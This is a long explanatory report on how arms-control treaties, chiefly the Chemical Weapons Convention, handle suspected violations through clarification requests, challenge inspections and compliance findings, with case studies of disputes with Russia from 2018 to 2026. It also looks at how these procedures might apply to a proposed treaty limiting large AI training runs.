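# How arms-control treaties handle suspected violations, and what a treaty on AI could take from them

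## What happens when one state suspects another of breaking a treaty

Arms-control treaties limit or ban weapons, and most of them have a procedure for when one member suspects another of cheating. The main examples with worldwide membership are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members give up nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear plants. The United States also signed a series of two-party treaties on missiles and warheads with the Soviet Union and later with Russia.

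A state party is a state that has joined a treaty in force. Compliance means meeting the treaty's obligations. Dunworth's *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019), a study of treaties on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), includes minor duties among these obligations, such as submitting data on time, as well as the central ban. Outright violations are rare. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a review for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that these treaties largely work, but that the few serious violations can badly damage a treaty and arms control as a whole.

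No world police force deals with states that violate treaties, and suspected violators seldom confess. North Korea, for example, refused access to IAEA inspectors while making repeated excuses and claiming full compliance throughout (Dorn and Scott, *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties*, 2000). A treaty's other members therefore need a way to find out what happened and decide how to respond.

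### Legal disputes and compliance concerns

"Dispute resolution" can mean settling a disagreement about what a treaty means or about what happened. The test ban forbids any nuclear explosion, for instance, but lawyers can argue over whether that includes a laboratory experiment that releases a trace of nuclear energy. States may also agree on the rule but disagree about the facts, such as whether an explosion took place under a particular mountain on a given day. Settling that question takes evidence rather than legal argument, and the best evidence is usually on the suspected state's territory.

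The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for disagreements over its interpretation or application and for suspected cheating. Under *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, disagreements go to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, which may include arbitration. They go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, only if both sides consent. Suspected cheating falls under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which provides for questions, deadlines and inspections. The last paragraph of Article XIV preserves the Article IX procedure. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has almost the same arrangement.

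The court has played very little part in practice. According to Dunworth, by 2019 no state had taken a dispute under the chemical convention there, and the convention's own bodies had never asked it for an advisory opinion. She suspects that the negotiators preferred to keep disputes inside the treaty. A state can also sue outside the treaty if both sides have accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands tried this against all nine nuclear-armed states over the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the United Kingdom was both a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and within the court's jurisdiction, and the claim against it failed too because the judges found no dispute between the two countries when the case was filed.

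Lang (1995), in *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations*, favors keeping the two procedures apart for a practical reason: they can interfere with or even block each other. This could happen if country A opened a formal legal dispute with country B over a suspected violation while country C demanded an inspection of B. The procedures also tend to produce different kinds of answer. A court has to decide whether a state broke an obligation, whereas a compliance body may well answer "more or less", and Lang expects political convenience to shape some of its results. The line between law and fact is not always clear. A state could admit to the laboratory experiment but deny that it counts as an explosion, and an inspection would not settle that.

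### Who does the judging and the watching

The chemical convention and the test ban each provide for an organisation with three parts. The conference of the states parties is the meeting of all members and has the greatest powers. The executive council is a smaller group of member states that runs the organisation between those meetings and deals with compliance concerns. The technical secretariat is the expert staff, under a director-general, who collect data and carry out inspections. The council's members are governments, but the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* forbids the secretariat's staff to take instructions from any government.

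Other treaties have smaller institutions or divide the work differently. The IAEA's Board of Governors fills the council's role. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit with no power to inspect anything. The treaties between Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions where the two sides discussed problems. The size of the body that judges suspected violations also matters. Lang warns that when every member may sit on it, clear statements are likely to give way to empty language.

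States also monitor each other directly with their own tools, such as satellites and seismic stations, known as national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to rely on these and eventually added data exchanges and on-site inspections, as UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) recounts. The test ban treaty lets a state use information from these tools to support a request for an inspection, as long as it gathered the information in line with international law. The tools are expensive to build and run, so some states can see far more than others.

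### The usual steps, in order

Dunworth describes the resulting procedures as a "compliance ladder" that rises from mild steps to severe ones. Few treaties contain every rung, but the order is roughly this:

1. **Notification.** A state party that sees something suspicious tells the suspected state, the treaty organisation or both. This puts the concern on record and gives the other side a chance to react. The alarm can also come from the organisation's own staff. IAEA inspectors must report non-compliance to their director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.

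2. **Clarification.** The suspecting state makes a clarification request, a formal question that the other state must answer within a set time: ten days under the chemical convention, 48 hours under the test ban. It can ask directly or have the executive council ask on its behalf. The step is there to clear away mistakes and misunderstandings before they grow. Much of this work happens without a formal request. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, cite a British account from 2003 of confidential questions to other members of the chemical convention. Some of those states corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit the site in question.

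3. **Council review.** If the answer does not satisfy the state that asked, it can take the matter to the executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention the council may call for a group of experts to examine the available data, and the asking state can demand a special session. The suspected state may take part even if it has no seat. Other governments now hear both sides, and the council can recommend a way to resolve the situation.

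4. **Inspection.** A team from the technical secretariat goes to the suspected site to establish facts. The chemical convention's term for a short-notice visit at another state's request is a challenge inspection, and the test ban's is an on-site inspection. Treaties differ on whether the council must vote to start one or vote to stop one. Rules on managed access let the inspected state shield unrelated secrets, but it must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

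5. **Finding.** A compliance finding is a formal decision by a treaty body that a state has or has not met its obligations. The inspectors supply the facts and governments make the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* draws the same line between monitoring, which is gathering data, and verification, which is a political judgement on that data.

6. **Measures.** The council normally begins by asking the state to put things right by a certain date. If the state fails to do so, the conference can suspend its rights under the treaty. In grave cases the conference can recommend collective measures to all members.

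7. **Referral.** The treaty organisation passes an unresolved case to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance*, the conference does this in cases "of particular gravity". The test ban also lets the executive council do it when the matter is urgent, and any member of the Biological Weapons Convention may complain to the Security Council directly.

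The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both urge states to seek clarification first "whenever possible", but both preserve the right to demand an inspection without waiting for it.

Governments have fought most openly over the step of formally finding that a state has broken a treaty. The IAEA's statute expressly authorises its board to find non-compliance, and the board did so in the cases of Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. Dorn and Scott report that during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States insisted that the treaty organisation should never vote on whether a member was complying. Under the final text, the council nevertheless considers, after a challenge inspection, whether any non-compliance has occurred. The United States continued to maintain that the final judgement belonged to each state. Under the test-ban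 treaty, the organisation's staff would distribute the monitoring data and leave members to draw their own conclusions.

The most severe responses are also weaker than they look. According to an article-by-article analysis of the test ban on the Federation of American Scientists website, the conference can recommend collective measures, including sanctions, but cannot impose them. Suspending a state's rights does hurt it somewhat. Dorn and Scott suggest that under the chemical convention a state could lose its vote, its freedom to trade in chemicals with other members and its right to call for challenge inspections. Any stronger action depends on the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Dunworth adds that the whole process needs political support to keep a case moving, and that even then it may contain a dispute without resolving it.

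### Why states agree to such steps

Evidence of a violation is often ambiguous. The test ban's sensors might record a tremor that looks like an explosion but detect none of the radioactive particles that should accompany one. Chalmers and Wingo quote the United Kingdom's argument that no known remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. Even a real breach may be an accident. Declassified American intelligence documents describe a very small Chinese nuclear experiment in 1993 that went out of control. Some states fall short because they lack money or expertise, and Lang points out that helping them is more sensible than punishing them. A state that asks for an explanation before making an accusation may learn which of these happened.

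Secrecy makes the evidence even harder to use. A government may have a satellite image or an intercepted message that it cannot show to anyone without revealing how it got it. If it does share the evidence, other governments may not understand or believe it. The suspected state may also have legitimate secrets at the site. International inspectors avoid some of these problems because they produce evidence that every member can read, while the rules on access protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

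A false accusation can send inspectors into sensitive sites for no good reason, and a state could use the procedure to harass a rival. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* therefore allows the council to penalise frivolous or abusive requests for inspections. The state that made the request may have to pay for the preparations, and it may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Dorn and Scott argue more broadly for an impartial forum, because without one the verdict comes from individual states, usually ones unfriendly to the accused, and carries less weight.

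States also want to delay unilateral action until the facts are established. Under international law, a worried government has several options outside the treaty, including withdrawal and countermeasures (acts in response to another state's breach). Dunworth considers it unsettled whether countermeasures are lawful under arms-control treaties, and thinks they are politically difficult without credible confirmation of the breach. Governments might not wait for that confirmation. Lang thinks unilateral measures are the more likely reaction when national security is at stake, and that they raise tensions.

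In 1981 Israel, which trusted neither Iraq's reports to the IAEA nor the agency's inspections, bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Dorn and Scott call the strike questionable under international law but Israel's doubts well founded. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, UN inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from the agency, whose inspections had not extended to undeclared sites. A compliance procedure will restrain a state that fears another's weapons only if that state believes inspectors would find any violations.

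Proposals for a treaty on AI face the same difficulties, because the activity they would restrict is hard to see from outside. One proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban the largest training runs, the computations that build an AI model. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and no state has adopted it. Runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps in a run, would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also require monitoring of every cluster of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity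 of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which the draft sets at 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen such chips at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². Distant stations can record the tremors from a nuclear test, but a training run produces none. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. A government that suspected a rival might have little more to go on than electricity use, chip sales or the word of an informant, and it would need a way to question the rival and have the answer checked.

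## The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for questions and inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the model for the dispute article in MIRI's draft AI treaty. Article IX's deadlines are measured in days for questions and mostly in hours for inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the convention, and its executive council has 41 member states.

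### Questions and deadlines

A state can directly question another state that it suspects of a violation. The OPCW's official text of the treaty requires the suspected state to answer as soon as possible, and no later than 10 days after the request. The answer must include enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information settles it. The two states may also agree on other ways to resolve the matter, including an inspection they arrange between themselves.

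A state can also go through the executive council. It can ask for any relevant information the council already holds, or ask the council to get an answer from the suspected state. In the second case, the council must forward the request through the director-general within 24 hours, the suspected state has 10 days to reply, and the council must pass the reply back within another 24 hours. This first round takes at most 12 days, slightly longer than asking directly. But the council must inform all members of the request, so other governments know that an answer is due.

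If the asking state finds the reply inadequate, it can have the council ask again. The group of experts may take part in this second round, and a state that is still dissatisfied can then request the special session of the council. The treaty sets no deadline for the second reply, the experts' report or the special session.

The state may ask for a special session of the conference of the states parties if its doubt remains 60 days after its request to the council, or earlier if it considers the matter urgent. The request needs the support of one third of the members, which meant 51 states in 2003, when the convention had 151. The session must normally open within 30 days of the request, so about three months could pass between the first request to the council and a meeting of the full membership.

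A late or empty answer brings no automatic penalty at any of these stages and only gives the asking state grounds to go further. A state under suspicion may also ask the council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct.

### Britain's informal questions

Governments can also ask questions without triggering any of these deadlines. The United Kingdom's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the treaty's first review conference, describes sending written questions to several other members. British officials based the questions on a close reading of declarations, the reports in which each state lists its past weapons and relevant chemical plants.

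The paper gives examples of what such a reading can reveal. A state might have declared making a different amount of chemical agent from the amount it said it had put into weapons. Another might report receiving chemical weapons from a supplier that had declared no such transfer. A third might be known to have a programme of protection against chemical weapons but have declared neither the programme nor the facility that supported it.

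The other governments generally replied in writing, and follow-up talks took place in most cases. Some exchanges ended well, with the corrected declarations and site visits that Chalmers and Wingo also mention. In others, the British accepted that they could never be completely sure, because accurate information about past activities no longer existed. Some exchanges were still going on. The officials had not formally invoked Article IX, with its 10-day limit, in any of these exchanges. Britain also answered questions about the conversion and destruction of its own former weapons plants.

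The United Kingdom named no countries and gave no totals, so an outsider cannot tell how serious the doubts were or how often the questions settled them. Many of the examples concern gaps in the records of old programmes, and a government running a secret weapons plant would have much more reason to stall. If a state refused to cooperate, the British could take a more formal approach, then make a request through the council, and ultimately seek a challenge inspection. They would skip the questions if a concern was serious and urgent enough. Formal requests under Article IX came later, in the disputes with Russia.

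### Starting a challenge inspection

Any state party can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, including sites the other state has never declared. The requesting state does not need the council's approval. The detailed rules are in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The request must identify the country, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour and, if it is incomplete, helps the requesting state complete it.

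The requesting state can give the exact location later, as long as the director-general can pass it to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case. They advised holding the location back to keep some surprise, since a suspected state would almost certainly hear of the request from a council member or notice the preparations. The advice has limits, because a guilty state already knows which site it has to clean up.

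The council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. The two states involved may not vote, but their exclusion does not lower the threshold, so, as Tucker notes, they in effect count as votes in favor of inspecting. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, and it goes ahead if nine of them abstain or are absent. It also goes ahead if the council fails to meet in time, and preparations continue while the council deliberates.

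Some governments suggested a further requirement, that a state try consultations before requesting an inspection. The European Union's *Challenge Inspections* (2003), another paper for the review conference, rejects this reading. It argues that Article IX sets out clarification and challenge inspections as separate procedures and makes neither a condition for the other. The passage that encourages consultation also uses "should", where a binding duty would normally take "shall". The treaty's wording clearly supports the European Union's position. The paper also argues that talks cannot settle a suspicion that a hidden plant makes chemical weapons from time to time, and that inspectors who come late may find nothing.

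### From the point of entry to the site

Once the team arrives, its members and the host government have to agree on the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. The requesting state proposes one, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different one, but it must enclose the whole of the original area. No citizen of either state may serve on the team. The latest times for an undeclared site are these:

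| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The director-general gives the host the request and the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or offers another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives the team access inside the requested perimeter |

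The last figure allows time for the two sides to dispute the perimeter. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final. Adding the 36 hours for the journey gives 108, and with the 12 hours' notice, a host can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns of the request. Inspectors can generally enter sites that the host has already declared much sooner. They must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites the only step allowed before access is a briefing of up to three hours. The inspection itself can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension.

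The experts at Tucker's workshop saw that a host could exploit the argument over the perimeter by proposing a larger area. This would keep the team farther from the suspect buildings during the wait and offer more places to hide things. The inspectors would have to either accept more ground to search or lose time by refusing. The US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right of the host, though others disputed that.

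While they wait, the inspectors may photograph and log traffic at the exits, take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter, and check vehicles on their way out. But they are not allowed to search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums, so a plant manager could have driven home with incriminating papers.

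### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the team and the host negotiate how much of each place the inspectors may see. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, for example, the government needs a separate criminal warrant for each owner who refuses entry.

The rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site allow the host to protect unrelated secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host can limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

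The host must then try to show that whatever it conceals does not serve the suspected purpose, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host has this duty because the inspectors cannot know what it is concealing. The host may not use national security as a pretext for hiding a violation.

British officials tested these rules at their own government's sites. John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office told the workshop that they had found no building too sensitive to allow inspectors some access, though the site needed careful preparation. The requesting state may also send an observer, whom the host should normally accept. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential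 information.

Brazil, India, the United States and several other countries have held trials too, but with teams of roughly ten people. These exercises are good evidence that inspectors can examine a secret site without learning all its secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a government determined to deceive them, because the hosts wanted the procedure to work. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find filled chemical munitions, but they may find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly indicates a violation.

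Inspectors cannot force their way in, but their final report, which goes to every member state, must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. A host that blocks the inspection may therefore avoid a finding of fact but still have to explain its conduct to the council.

### Judging the result

The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days. The council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request fell within its scope and whether the requesting state abused its right. Both states may take part in this review, although neither could vote on stopping the inspection.

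If the council finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. This is milder than the test ban's penalties. But Article VIII, paragraph 36, which sets out the council's powers over non-compliance, also covers abuse of treaty rights. A state that made a malicious request could therefore, in principle, face the same process as one that broke the ban on chemical weapons.

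Under that paragraph, the council first consults the states involved and, where appropriate, asks for corrective action by a set date. If it thinks further action is necessary, it can inform all members, refer the matter to the conference or recommend measures for the conference to adopt. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", it must take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Decisions of substance need 28 votes, two thirds of all council members.

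Article XII leaves the heavier measures to the conference. If a state misses the council's deadline, the conference may act on the council's recommendation and restrict or suspend the state's rights until it complies, as it did to Syria in 2021. It cannot expel a state, because the convention guarantees every party membership in the OPCW. The conference's other powers are the collective measures and UN referrals at the top of the compliance ladder. The conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

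The text is less clear on who has the final word on whether a state complied, a question that had already divided the negotiators. The council votes by majority, so a single member cannot block a decision. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and later spent 13 years at the OPCW, infers from the voting rules in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the council has the power to decide. The inference is reasonable, but it does not oblige a government that disagrees with the council to change its own assessment.

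Article XIV, on legal disputes, gives the council and the conference gentler powers. The council can offer its good offices as a go-between, urge the parties to begin the procedure they have chosen, and recommend a time limit. The conference can set up a body to work on the dispute or assign it to an existing one. Either may request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice if the General Assembly authorises it. Trapp reads the article's final paragraph as a safeguard against a state using a legal dispute to escape the compliance procedure.

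### Why no state has requested an inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Tucker found no case in the first five years, and Trapp found none by 2019. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging the convention's members to set a precedent.

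In 2003 the European Union took the absence of challenge inspections as a good sign. During the negotiations some governments had feared that states would make many frivolous requests, and none had done so. The EU's member governments also saw challenge inspections primarily as a deterrent, which can work without being used. The absence of inspections does show that states had not abused the right to request them, but it can't show that the deterrent worked, because there would also have been no inspections if violators had cheated and nobody had dared to challenge them.

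The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but no inspection followed in either case. Tucker lists several reasons states might hesitate to request an inspection. A request might expose intelligence sources, and the accused state might respond by demanding an inspection in return. A poorly executed first inspection could also damage the credibility of the whole treaty. Yet some officials and analysts feared that the right to request inspections would lose its deterrent value if states continued not to use it.

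The procedure's reputation may also have discouraged requests. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, complained that some members treated a challenge inspection as an abuse of political power. According to Trapp, the council decided almost everything by consensus for about 15 years, and put off or avoided decisions when members could not agree. A challenge inspection does not need consensus, but requesting one would have broken sharply with that habit.

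The workshop's imaginary case also included practical obstacles. The United States suspected a state-owned chemical complex of about 700 acres, and the secretariat estimated that it needed 30 inspectors. The secretariat had no aircraft of its own and no separate fund for the inspection. The two airlines with daily flights to the country each had only ten free seats per flight for the next five days. These details were fictional, but the OPCW did have to rely on commercial flights, because it had judged owning or chartering aircraft too expensive.

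The war in Syria provides the best test of these explanations. When reports of chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the convention, members had both a serious suspicion and a right to inspect. They also had a stronger tool than Article IX. In 2013 the council had told the secretariat to inspect any further site that a member identified as part of Syria's weapons programme, unless the director-general considered it unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The council could not block such an inspection. According to Trapp, nobody used this procedure either, so the blocking vote in Article IX cannot have been the main obstacle.

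Trapp thinks states saw formal inspections as too politically risky and feared that a failed one would damage the procedure itself. The director-general instead set up special missions with the Syrian government's consent. This let investigators start work without a request for a challenge inspection, but members had not negotiated the missions' terms of reference in advance. The missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and opponents could attack their methods as biased or improper. Inspectors acting under Article IX could at least have pointed to rules that every member, including Syria, had accepted on joining.

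## Requests to Russia under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2018 to 2026

No member has used the convention's challenge inspections, but members ask each other formal questions, and some of the hardest have gone to Russia. Four disputes with Russia since 2018 concern a nerve agent in an English city, tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine, and two poisonings of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia denies all the accusations. The later requests followed Article IX more closely than the first, but none of the disputes is known to have produced a compliance finding.

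### Salisbury and the choice of channel

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. On 12 March the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, summoned the Russian ambassador and asked whether Russia had attacked the Skripals or had lost control of its nerve agent. He wanted an answer by the end of the next day, and he wanted Russia to give the OPCW a full account of the Novichok programme.

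Russia denied any involvement. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Britain should have sent a request under Article IX, which would have given Russia ten days to respond, and should have let Russia examine the substance. Britain did not consider this an answer and expelled 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March.

The objection was partly valid, because both countries had accepted the ten-day period when they joined the convention and Johnson allowed about a day and a half. But the treaty does not stop a government from asking through its foreign ministry, and Russia could have answered the question while objecting to the channel.

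Instead, at the end of March, the Russian embassy in London sent the Foreign Office 14 questions of its own. Russia then called a special session of the executive council for 4 April and proposed a joint investigation with Britain. The British delegation refused to let a suspect help run the inquiry, and the council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

Britain had meanwhile invited OPCW experts to take their own samples. In April 2018 the organisation confirmed the British identification of the poison and reported that it was very pure. High purity suggests that a skilled laboratory made the poison, but it does not identify the country. The case against Russia came from detectives and intelligence officers. British prosecutors charged two men in September, and the government identified them as Russian military intelligence officers. A public inquiry concluded in December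 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the operation. The most lasting result at the OPCW came in 2019, when the members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of chemicals.

### Navalny's first poisoning and the counter-questions

Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow on 20 August 2020. He spent two days in a hospital in Omsk before an air ambulance took him to Berlin, where a German military laboratory found a Novichok agent. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW experts took blood and urine samples in Berlin. In October the OPCW reported that the samples contained a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the convention's list.

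Russia made the first formal request in this case. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports that the Russian mission wrote to the German one on 23 September under paragraph 2 of Article IX, which covers direct questions between states, and demanded everything Germany had on the case, including test results and clinical samples. Russian officials said that without this material they had no evidence of a crime to investigate. Yet the attack had happened in Russia, and doctors in Omsk had treated Navalny first and taken their own samples.

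In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia four questions under the same paragraph, mainly about what it had done to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory. Russia replied with more questions. The 45 states did not accept this as an answer, but none of them demanded an inspection.

Article IX also lets a suspected state question its accusers, who have the same ten days to answer. Sometimes it needs to ask, because it cannot explain a laboratory result it has not seen. But asking does not release it from its own duty to provide enough information to settle the doubt. Germany's blood samples might have helped Russia dispute the poison's identity, but Russia could have described its own investigation without them.

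The treaty does not say which side must answer first, and it gives no neutral official the power to rule that a reply is inadequate. After a couple of exchanges, each side can claim to be waiting for the other. Governments with no stake in the case then see accusations from both sides, and many prefer to stay out of it. The suspected state risks little by replying with counter-questions, because an empty answer carries no penalty.

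### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but bans armies from using them as a method of warfare. The gas seldom kills by itself, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into the open, where the other side can shoot them.

Germany raised the matter at the council's meeting in July 2023, citing a 2 May broadcast of the Russian state television news programme *Vremya*. The broadcast showed Russian forces near Donetsk dropping tear gas from drones to clear Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Germany (2023) later told the conference of the states parties that it had asked the Russian delegation to comment and received no answer at the July meeting. In October 2023 Germany and six other states formally put their questions to Russia, and the exchange then moved up to the council.

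The charges grew more serious in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent that German forces fired at Allied troops in the First World War (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*). Russia denied using illegal munitions and accused Ukraine of using them.

Ukraine got evidence without Russia's cooperation by asking the OPCW for technical assistance visits, in which experts come to the requesting member's territory to collect or check evidence. These visits need neither the accused state's consent nor a vote in the OPCW's council. The first report, in November 2024, confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line. Free Malaysia Today's *Kyiv urges 'decisive action' after report on banned chemical weapons* (2024) describes this as the first confirmation of riot control gas in areas of active fighting. The experts also corroborated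 the chain of custody, the record of who had handled the samples.

A second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region the previous October, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine told the council that by March 2026 there had been three visits and three reports, and that independent laboratories had found CS in each case. Russia's representative counted four visits by September.

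These findings are good evidence that tear gas was present where the Ukrainians took their samples, but they do not show who released it. Police forces around the world use CS, and TAG24's *US "appalled" by Russia's reported use of banned riot gas in Ukraine* notes that the OPCW did not identify the origin of the gas it found in 2024. The findings also provide little evidence of scale, because the laboratories have tested samples from very few of the incidents Ukraine has reported. Ukraine had reported 4,950 incidents by late 2024, according to a joint statement that Lithuania submitted to the conference, and it counted more than 12,500 by March 2026. Ukraine's summary of the three reports mentions only CS, so the American charge about chloropicrin lacks the same support.

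*Russia Doubts the Honesty of OPCW Experts Who Took Samples in Ukraine* (Balakirev, 2026) quotes Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's permanent representative to the OPCW, complaining that the experts' report was full of inconsistencies and manipulation. Tarabrin also pointed out that the technical secretariat had still not named a culprit. Yet a year earlier he had told the council that any attempt to identify those responsible went beyond the convention (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). If Russia holds both positions, it could reject any OPCW finding, whether or not the finding named a culprit.

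The dispute over identifying users of chemical weapons dates to 2018, when the conference voted to let the secretariat identify those who had used them in Syria. The decision also let the secretariat help any member investigating an attack on its own territory. Russia considers the decision illegal. Ukraine used it, and on 17 November 2026 its government published an investigation of an attack in September 2024. According to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, Ukraine says that a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench and that Ukrainians later collected samples there.

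The OPCW had a narrower role in this investigation than Ukraine. Its designated laboratories confirmed the presence of CS, and the organisation confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). The conclusion that Russia was responsible is Ukraine's own, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Russia's envoy claimed that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

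On 25 November, 34 states and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents in the war. By then Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 incidents. The signatories also wanted the perpetrators identified "through the mechanisms of the OPCW", so even Ukraine's supporters did not regard its report as conclusive.

Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chemicals, in about 40 notes over three years, according to Sputnik's *OPCW Experts May Visit Russia in 2027* (2026). At the council's July 2026 session, Russia accused Ukrainian forces of using munitions filled with chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April, according to Aleshin's *Russia Awaits OPCW Reaction to Ukraine's Violations* (2026). Russia also accused them of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids.

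Ukraine calls these charges baseless and says that Russia avoids the treaty's means of checking them. Tarabrin blames people inside the OPCW who, he says, do not want to send experts to Russia because a visit might damage Ukraine's image as the innocent side. In November 2026 he was still negotiating with the secretariat and hoped for a visit in 2027. Russia had also invited OPCW experts in 2020, after the first attack on Navalny, but the two sides never agreed on the terms.

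### Epibatidine and the request of March 2026

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024, and Russian officials attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned a second time, with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. Kiprinform's *Five European governments say tests show Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine* (2026) reports that the governments relied on analyses of samples from his body, which they said "conclusively" confirmed the toxin. The OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2026) records that the five governments wrote jointly to the organisation's director-general on the day of the announcement, and that Britain had the letter circulated to the council.

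Russia answered before anyone had made a formal request. Tarabrin said his government had sent the secretariat a note rejecting the "absurd insinuations" and was always ready for an expert discussion based on facts, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Russia also argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover epibatidine and that the OPCW therefore cannot consider the case, as Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* reports.

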